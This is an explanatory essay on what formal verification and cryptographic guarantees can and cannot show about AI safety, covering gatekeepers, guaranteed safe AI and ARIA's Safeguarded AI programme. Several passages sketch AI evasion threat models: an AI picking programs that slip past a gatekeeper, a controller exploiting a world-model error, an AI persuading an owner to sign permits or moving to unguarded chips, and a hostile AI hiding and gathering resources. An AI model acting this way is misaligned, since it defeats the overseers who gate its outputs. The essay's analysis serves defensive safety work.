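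In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, such as "never outputs the password". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description. An algorithm can easily check whether a description has at most 100 states, for instance, but safety depends mostly on what a system does.

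Any future AI system that runs on a digital computer is a program, whatever its architecture, and so is any AI system built to check it. A more intelligent checker may judge more programs correctly, but never all of them.

### A system that changes its goal when a program stops

In a preprint, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, use the halting problem to show that no algorithm can certify in advance, for every system, that the system will keep its goal forever. Their proof has five steps:

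1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Build a system S with two possible goals. Under goal 0 it performs action 0, and under goal 1 it performs action 1. S starts with goal 0, and its owner wants it to keep that goal.
3. At each step, S simulates one more instruction of P running on x. As long as P has not stopped, S keeps goal 0. Once P stops, S switches to goal 1 for good.
4. S therefore keeps its goal forever exactly when P never stops on x.
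5. Suppose a certifier could read the description of any system and always determine correctly whether it would keep its goal. Applied to S, the certifier would reveal whether P stops on x. It would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Each step of S is simple and finishes quickly, even if P runs forever. Adding more certifiers doesn't help, because a combination of certifying programs is itself a program.

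A program with such a trigger can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds an exception. Searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found none, but nobody knows whether the safe will stay closed forever.

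Li and colleagues state that their theorem concerns an unbounded future. One can learn whether S keeps its goal for the next million steps by simulating them. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to a certifier that may answer "I don't know", or to a restricted class of systems that leaves out the simulators.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle's paper, also a preprint, is about a gatekeeper that reads code written by an AI assistant and has to determine whether the code may run. The gatekeeper follows a finite rulebook, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for each of its verdicts. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements and proves that no pair of rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, can be complete for any of them:

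| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it does | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Checkable evidence can establish only what a finite record of a program's behaviour can prove. A record can prove that a program has opened a safe, but if the program has kept the safe closed for a thousand steps, it may still open it on the next. Similarly, if the program has not yet answered a request, the record can't show whether it is slow or will never answer.

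Every rulebook that never permits an unsafe program also fails to permit some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of these safe programs. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens a vault, which counts as unsafe, if it finds any. The rulebook cannot permit the program, because the program would then find the evidence and open the vault. The search therefore never ends, and the program is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program, and a longer rulebook fails to permit a longer program of the same kind.

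A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If one were, a program could run the gatekeeper on itself, wait for the verdict and do the opposite before time ran out. The same problem affects finite machines. A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer examining a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

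These are worst cases, and ordinary programs may rarely come close to them. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is encouraging for code with accidental faults, but it is much weaker evidence about code from an AI system that is trying to get past the gatekeeper, since such a system would look for the programs that random sampling almost never produces.

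### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's preprint extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. It represents self-modification as a rule that takes any program and returns its next version. If a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule will change that program's safety status. As Gumbau Mezquita says, this is Rice's theorem applied to a different property.

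A small example refutes the paper's next conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Let "safe" mean that a system answers every question, and let version 0 always answer 0. The modification rule makes each new version compare the previous version's answer to a question with its answer to question 0. If the two are equal, the new version returns that answer plus one, and if they differ, it runs forever. Version 1 therefore always answers 1, version 2 always answers 2, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line induction proves that every version answers every question. The rule still satisfies the conditions of the theorem, because it makes any program that gives different answers to different questions run forever on at least one of them. No algorithm can predict the rule's effect on all programs, but that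 doesn't prevent a proof that this particular program stays safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether it helps to consider only finite machines. A checker can settle the question for any single finite machine by exhaustive search, though the search may take far too long. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can do the same for claims about finite machines of every size.

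*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes its result about certifying improvements as "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". It adds that no general method can find even one improvement in a list of proposals, because the program that generates the proposals can be written to react to the searcher. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds that if a statistical classifier approves modifications, then under most practical limits on risk the system either accumulates unsafe changes or almost stops improving. The paper finds that verifying each change before approving it avoids this problem.

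### Whether the theorems make AI safety impossible

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it is mathematically impossible for AI to be both general and verifiably safe. The theorems support the claim that no checker can judge every system correctly, but not the conclusion drawn from it, that no general system can be shown to be safe.

Rice's theorem has applied to ordinary software since 1953, but engineers have still proved properties of chips and train controllers because they write each program with its proof in mind and change the program if the proof fails. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows that, in general, a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must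 admit and none it must refuse. The list can leave out any number of other safe programs.

The theorems rule out building any system at all and relying on a perfect checker to sort the safe ones from the unsafe ones. This matters for AI because developers currently train large models without considering whether anyone could prove things about them. Such a model may have a safety proof that nobody finds, or no proof at all, and the theorems can't be used to tell which. They also leave open whether a very capable AI system can be designed to be provably safe. A program that does nothing is easy to prove safe, so the difficulty is designing one that is both provably safe and useful.

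Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short outline of ongoing work, makes two narrower claims about difficulty. One is that a simplified form of the task in which an AI system checks whether it has interpreted its instructions consistently is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but many practical cases are easy, and engineers routinely solve large ones. As far as anyone knows, then, the result rules out only a check that is always both fast and complete.

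The other claim is that no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. Young writes this as I(O; I) < H(O), where H(O) is the uncertainty about what really counts as harm and I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Information theory alone gives only "≤". The strict inequality requires assuming that the specification doesn't determine what counts as harm, which is already most of the conclusion. The assumption is plausible, but the mathematics adds little support for it.

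### Secrecy against unlimited computing power

The one-time pad is a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the number 4071, and the two have secretly agreed on a random key, 8356. She adds the key to the message digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum:

| Message | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Ciphertext | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

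Bob subtracts the key and recovers the message. An eavesdropper sees only 2327. For each of the 10,000 possible messages, exactly one key would have produced 2327, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext therefore leaves the probability of each message m as it was before:

Pr(message = m | ciphertext = 2327) = Pr(message = m)

If a four-digit number is encrypted with a one-time pad, an eavesdropper who tries all 10,000 keys gets every four-digit number once and can't tell which is right. A faster computer doesn't help, because it only produces the same list sooner. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949 and also showed that secrecy this strong needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

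The guarantee assumes that the key is random, secret and used once. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the messages. The Soviet Union reused some of its pads in the 1940s, which allowed American codebreakers to read parts of its messages. The specification also covers only secrecy. An attacker who can alter the ciphertext can change its first digit from 2 to 3, and Bob will read 5071.

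### Security against every efficient attacker

A key as long as everything one ever sends is impractical, so most encryption relies on limits to the attacker's computing power. Cryptographers often support the security of such encryption with a reduction proof, which shows that anyone who could break the code efficiently could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem efficiently. If no efficient algorithm can solve the problem, the code is secure against every efficient attacker.

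Michael Rabin's encryption scheme from 1979 is a clear example. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. An attacker has to find square roots in this arithmetic. The reduction turns any attacker that can do so into a method for factoring N. With N = 77, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
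2. Give 23 to the attacker and ask for a square root. There are four of them: 10, 67, 32 and 45.
3. The attacker can't know which one we started from. Half the time it returns 32 or 45.
4. Suppose it returns 45. Since 45² and 10² leave the same remainder, 77 divides 45² − 10² = (45 − 10)(45 + 10) = 35 × 55.
5. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

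If the attacker returns 10 or 67, we try again with a new random number. The argument holds however the attacker finds square roots, so the attacker could be a mathematician, a neural network or a machine from the next century. But the result assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Mathematicians believe it is hard for ordinary computers because they have searched for a fast method for a long time without finding one.

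Both kinds of guarantee stay precise without a description of the attacker because they are guarantees about the cipher. In the notation of a safety guarantee, the cipher is the system S, and cryptographers know every detail of it. The attacker belongs to the world model, W, where the proof needs only a limit on what the attacker knows or how much it can compute. With a future AI system, the unknown part is usually S itself. A limit on an AI system's computing power can help to show that it cannot read an encrypted file, and some researchers propose to restrain AI with locks of this kind, but such a limit can't show that the system will give good medical advice.

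### Codes for a computer that does not exist yet

Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers larger than any yet built. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and can solve some problems much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 1994, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large quantum computer factor large numbers efficiently. This would break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme whose public key includes the product of two secret primes.

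Shor's algorithm factors a number N by using a repeating pattern. For N = 15, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and this cycle repeats every four steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 1. So 15 divides 4² − 1 = (4 − 1)(4 + 1) = 3 × 5, which gives the two factors. For a large N, the hard part is finding the length of the cycle, which the quantum computer does.

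Shor could prove this without knowing what quantum computers would be made of, because his argument relies only on the mathematical rules for operations on qubits. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a version of the argument that a computer can check for RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit key. The paper's baseline is a machine with about 6,200 error-free qubits.

A reduction to factoring is still a valid proof after Shor's algorithm, but it no longer protects anyone against an attacker with a large quantum computer. Cryptographers therefore replaced factoring with other hard problems. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its security depends on how hard it is to solve a large system of linear equations when each contains a small random error. School algebra is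 enough to solve the system without the errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve it with errors and hundreds of unknowns, on classical or quantum computers.

This preparation has to happen before a quantum computer can break the encryption, since an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later. In *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, Jacobs reports that NIST recommends phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) supports a draft NIST timetable that would disallow these systems after 2035. He doesn't expect large enough quantum computers by 2030, but he prefers security that doesn't depend on slow progress.

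### When the hard problem turns out to be easy

SIKE was a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards. Its security depended on how hard it is to find a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied the underlying scheme since 2011, and in July 2022 SIKE advanced to another round of NIST's evaluation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

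The attack didn't need a quantum computer. To make the scheme work, SIKE published the positions of some extra points along with each curve, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to find the secret map from those points. Their attack doesn't solve the more general problem, in which the extra points aren't given. There was no mistake in the argument that SIKE was secure if the version with the extra points was hard, but that version wasn't hard.

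SIKE shows how much a reduction proof depends on its assumption that a problem is hard. Eleven years of failed attempts to solve the problem turned out to be weak evidence for that assumption. The proof did replace a vague question (can anyone break this code?) with a precise one that mathematicians could attack directly, and they found the weakness before SIKE became a standard.

### How large the quantum computer has to be

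The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen quickly. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million noisy qubits. In 2025, Gidney reduced this to under a million, but with a longer running time of up to a week. He kept the same hardware assumptions, including a square grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours and an error in one of every 1,000 operations.

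Most of the qubits are there to correct errors. Gidney's algorithm needs about 1,400 reliable "logical" qubits, each made from many physical ones:

- 1,280 of them mostly sit in storage, at 430 physical qubits each, which makes 550,400.
- 131 are in active use, at 1,352 each, which makes 177,112.
- The workspace for the computation takes another 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million. The savings since 2019 came from better mathematics: approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, a denser way to store idle ones, and a more efficient way to prepare the special states that the computation uses up. Gidney saw no way to reduce the total by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions.

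Several groups have since changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Iceberg Quantum, keeps Gidney's error rate but connects qubits over longer distances, which allows more efficient error correction. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports an estimate for machines that use single atoms as qubits. The latest figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which uses qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

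| Date | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| March 2026 | 26,000 | About seven months | Single atoms |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

Only the 2019 and 2025 figures are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the February design needs ten connections per qubit and error-correcting codes that researchers have not yet simulated extensively, so it may be harder to build than a larger but simpler machine. The October figure assumes that a cat qubit goes 100 years between errors of the suppressed type. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* says the team's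 best reported time is 44 minutes. With one such error per hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) adds that the work has not been peer reviewed and that Alice & Bob, the company behind it, has a commercial interest in the result.

Even a perfect estimate of this sort would not guarantee that RSA is safe, because it shows that a certain machine would be enough to break the code, not that a smaller one would fail. The 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits would have been a poor safety margin, since the estimated requirement fell by 95% in six years with no change in the assumed hardware. A guarantee would need a proven minimum for the size of the machine, and nobody has one. The post-quantum standards avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker has a large quantum computer.

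### Side channels

A correct proof about a code can also fail because the attacker has information that the proof assumes they lack. A side channel is an unintended source of such information, such as the time a device takes or the power it uses.

RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power. A common method goes through the binary digits of the secret from left to right. For each digit it squares the current number, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by the original number. If the secret is 13, or 1101 in binary, the device does this:

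| Digit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | square, multiply | square, multiply | square | square, multiply |

If squaring and multiplying use different amounts of power, someone with a probe on the power cable can read a secret exponent such as 1101 without factoring anything. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that differences in running time alone could reveal secret keys, and in 1999 he and two colleagues did the same with power consumption. In 2023, researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the scheme that became the new ML-KEM standard, performed a division whose duration could depend on secret data.

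Even a machine that uses a one-time pad can leak its messages. A declassified history by the US National Security Agency, *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, describes a teletype machine from the Second World War that encrypted messages with a one-time key. A researcher at Bell Telephone noticed that the machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and that he could read the original message from them. Engineers then recorded its signals from a building across the street and recovered about 75% of the text. Shannon's theorem applies to an eavesdropper who sees only the ciphertext, so this leak does not contradict it.

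Engineers can add known leaks to the model. For example, they can require that a program perform the same sequence of operations whatever the key is, and then prove that it does. The new proof covers timing but not sound, heat or anything else that nobody has thought to list. It holds for every attacker that receives only the listed information, but the attacker's design matters again because a more capable attacker may notice a signal that the people who wrote the list missed.

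## Guarantees about outputs, relative to a model of the world

In a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, an unknown AI system suggests an action, a plan or a program, and nobody carries it out until a verifier has shown that it meets a specification in a model of the world. The guarantee is about the suggestion, so it doesn't depend on the architecture of the system that made it. Similarly, cryptographers don't need to describe an attacker in detail, because their guarantee is about the cipher.

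In a 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The paper's 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some approaches in the family prove properties of the AI system itself instead of checking its outputs.

### A gate between the AI and the world

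The check has four steps:

1. The AI system proposes an output, such as a setting for a machine.
2. The world model gives the possible consequences, as a range or as probabilities.
3. The verifier compares these consequences with the specification and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.
4. If the result is good enough, the output goes ahead. Otherwise the AI has to try again, or a simpler backup system takes over.

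The system S in the safety guarantee now consists of the gate and the backup, which engineers can design and describe today. The AI is now part of the environment W, and it may propose anything.

The undecidability of program behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the gate may reject any proposal it can't prove safe. It can also require the AI to supply the proof. Finding a proof is often very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People then have to trust the checker but not the AI.

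### Checking a pump setting

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The specification is that the tank must hold between 200 and 800 m³ of water throughout the next six hours. The world model contains three facts:

- The tank holds 500 m³ now, according to a gauge that is accurate to within 10 m³.
- The pump delivers within 5% of its setting.
- The town uses between 30 and 50 m³ an hour.

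The AI proposes a setting of 80 m³ an hour. If every quantity has its middle value, the tank gains 40 m³ an hour and ends at 740 m³, which is acceptable. But the tank might really hold 510 m³, the pump might deliver 84 m³ an hour and the town might use only 30. The tank would then end at 834 m³, so the verifier rejects the setting and returns this case as a counterexample.

The AI now proposes 60. The tank can reach at most 510 + 6 × (63 − 30) = 708 m³. It can't fall below 490 m³ either, because even the weakest pumping (57 m³ an hour) exceeds the heaviest use (50 m³ an hour). The verifier accepts. In general, a setting u passes if it meets both of these conditions:

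510 + 6(1.05u − 30) ≤ 800

490 + 6(0.95u − 50) ≥ 200

Every whole number from 2 to 74 does. The guarantee would be the same if the AI were a neural network, a pair of dice or a kind of program nobody has invented yet.

### Where the uncertainty has gone

The calculation has no term for uncertainty about the AI, but it depends completely on the three facts in the model. Suppose a fire breaks out and the hydrants raise the town's use to 100 m³ an hour. With the pump at 60, the tank still holds at least 232 m³ after six hours. With the pump at 10, which also passes the check, the tank runs dry in less than six hours.

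A harmless but faulty controller would choose 10 on the day of a fire only by bad luck, but an AI system that was trying to cause damage could choose it on purpose if it learned of the fire before the verifier did. So an error in the model that hardly matters for ordinary proposals can matter a lot when a capable system searches for proposals that exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure, so a specification for a strong planner may have to be very accurate.

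The specification in the example also omits the quality of the water, the electricity bill and anything that happens after the sixth hour. With a setting of 74, the tank could hold 796 m³ after six hours and pass the limit five minutes later. Someone has to verify a new setting before then, or the backup has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping such approvals short, since a shorter period leaves less to predict. Monitoring the model's assumptions also helps. A flow meter on the tank would reveal the fire within minutes, and the backup could then turn up the pump.

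### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked, not by how likely it is to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
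| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models from scientists | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas that use neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
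| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
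| 9 | | | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a verifier that gives strong guarantees. The check on the pump reaches level 10, because anyone can redo the arithmetic, but its specification is only at level 3. Its world model is also at level 3 at best, since the figures for the town's use presumably come from past records.

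Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, or that a neural network could learn a probability for each of many competing theories. They suggest a worst-case approach for people, who are especially hard to predict, as with the range of 30 to 50 m³ an hour for the town's use.

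The specification may be even harder to write than the world model. For example, it might say that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person who follows it and on many facts about their life, so the world model would have to contain those facts. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which would bring back the need to understand the AI system.

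Dalrymple and colleagues defend using a world model by comparing the problem to chess. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, and it may likewise be easier to describe the world in which an AI acts than to explain the AI. They add that an AI could endanger humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves, while a dangerous AI only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. Humans might also be unable to read or audit the AI's own model.

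### Limits that no AI can break

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that some constraints apply to any AI system, however capable. No AI can do what physical law forbids or produce a valid proof of a false statement. If breaking into a machine would require either, greater intelligence doesn't help.

Suppose an AI chip runs only while it holds a permit that its owner has signed with a secret key within the last 24 hours. The chip can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without solving a very hard mathematical problem. If the owner stops signing, the chip stops within a day, whatever AI is running on it. An attacker might open the chip to extract a key, so Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys.

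In the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple parts such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and derive each system's proof from the proofs for its parts. The intended results include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

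The premise about physical law is hard to dispute, but it guarantees less than it seems to. An AI that can't forge the owner's signature could persuade the owner to sign, or move to chips that need no permit. The permit's cryptography can also fail if the mathematical problem it relies on turns out to be easy, or if the designers missed a side channel. Physical law limits what an intruder can do to the chip, but engineers still have to work out everything it allows.

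### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson set out a detailed case against the proposal in 2024, and Omohundro replied to it. Dickson argues generally that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

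Omohundro answers that engineers can design physical systems so that their safety is provable, just as they can write programs that avoid the halting problem. He adds that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules that experiments support. This is a good reason to expect that engineers will be able to verify more machines than they can today. But a proof about a lander's design doesn't rule out a defective transistor in the physical lander.

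Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and especially biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. Omohundro replies that physicists do have complete laws for everyday phenomena. The standard model of particle physics and general relativity cover processes at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, they are hard to calculate with. By one estimate from the debate that followed, direct calculations from the theory of quarks could handle about two protons or neutrons, while the nucleus of an oxygen atom contains 16. Scientists who study water therefore use approximations, and they learn how accurate these are largely from experiments. Such a model may be excellent, but its error bounds are measured rather than proven. A weaker form of Dickson's objection therefore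 still holds. The rules may exist, but nobody can derive a cell's behaviour from them with a proven limit on the error.

**Threats too complex to model.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could design DNA sequences if a verifier shows that the risk of harm stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

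Omohundro replies that his aim is narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure by proving, for example, that attackers of a specified kind cannot extract a secret key. Narrowing the aim also helps with DNA. An engineer could prove that a synthesiser never produces a sequence from a given list of pathogens, because this only requires comparing strings of letters. The proof would not cover a dangerous virus that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection therefore defeats the broad DNA proposal but not the narrow one.

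Narrowing doesn't always make the model small. Suppose the rule is that an AI-written program must not damage any other computer on the internet. An ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database. To rule that out, the world model would need the code of every machine the program could reach, including undiscovered bugs.

Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data on the present state of whatever it simulates. Dickson cites a map of a tiny piece of human brain, published in 2024 after years of work. It covered about a millionth of the brain and took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would be out of date as soon as the brain changed.

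Omohundro points out that engineers can choose a system whose safety depends on a few quantities they can measure. The verifier of the pump setting needed only one gauge reading with a stated error, not the position of every water molecule. But this works only when many starting states lead to the same acceptable outcome. A reader's actions after talking to a chatbot may depend on details of the reader's mind that no instrument measures.

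Dickson also doubts that other people could easily check such guarantees. A customer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser without being able to tell whether the machine on the table matches the one in the proof. For an AI service on the internet, the customer can't even look at the machine. Omohundro hopes that tamper-detecting hardware will solve this. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme on such guarantees, still lists it as an open problem.

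Omohundro also concedes that a hostile AI could hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure. His preferred long-term arrangement requires every AI to operate on a single proven infrastructure. A gate gives no guarantee about an AI whose owner doesn't use the gate.

### The cost in competitiveness

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has argued that formal verification is overrated, partly because it would make a developer less competitive. Verification takes time, and a gate also blocks every useful output that the verifier can't show is safe. Competitors without a gate can sell those outputs. For example, if a developer can't specify "harmful advice", a strict gate would have to stop its chatbot from giving any advice.

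Classic projects in formal verification took a lot of labour. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), it took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. SeL4 had 9,300 lines of code, which works out to about 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

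Dalrymple and colleagues expect the work required to fall over time. Once researchers have written a good specification and built the tools, they can reuse them for the next AI system, whereas thorough testing must be redone for each system. AI systems could also write most of the proofs. Both arguments are convincing for software, where engineers can reuse a specification such as "never reads another program's memory" almost unchanged. They are less convincing for outputs that affect society, because the world model would need constant revision, partly to account for changes that AI itself causes.

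Companies might accept the cost if a law required it or if their competitors agreed to accept it too. The British programme originally aimed to help bring about such an agreement.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, first directed by Dalrymple, has come closest to testing the whole proposal. Under its original thesis of early 2024, researchers would show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work with mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple, writes that the demonstration was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

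The programme had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would receive £18 million to build AI that could use them. Other teams would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. In April 2025 the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on this last part (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

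ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial AI would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

The programme then changed its applications as well. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* says the programme will focus on cybersecurity and will not go ahead with a planned second round for physical systems. Existing projects could finish. ARIA had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says the pace of progress has proved this wrong. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less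 likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI by helping people build secure software and infrastructure.

This is some evidence for the worry about competitiveness, since developers released powerful models without waiting for gatekeepers. ARIA changed course before anyone had built and tested the full gatekeeper, so this is not evidence that it failed technically. Early work on physical applications has mostly been preparation. For example, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply processes and identified promising uses. It is still working with companies to build the AI systems.

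ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the team uses the last week to study the attacks and choose a new target. Unlike the proof, the attacks can expose gaps in the specification or false assumptions.

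### Code that comes with a proof

Software suits the proposal much better than biology does. The world model for a program can consist of the inputs it may receive and what an attacker can do, because engineers wrote the rest of the system. The best-known example is seL4. Another is CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into processor instructions), which took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. From 2012 to 2017, a US military research programme called HACMS used verified components in vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, reports that expert attackers could not break the helicopter's flight-control software.

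AI is now reducing the labour of formal verification. A benchmark published in 2025 tested whether language models could write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, using 12,504 formal specifications. ARIA reports that general-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. Those models are now at least a year old. The failures waste time but do little harm, because the proof checker rejects a program whose proof is wrong.

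In 2026, a team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns exactly the original. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI works, but it covers only what the specification states. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

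These projects are far smaller than the software that society relies on. But a proof checker written today can check a program from an AI system that nobody has designed yet, and the guarantee would be as strong as for a program written by a person. It would cover only what the program does, not what else the AI might do or how people use the program.

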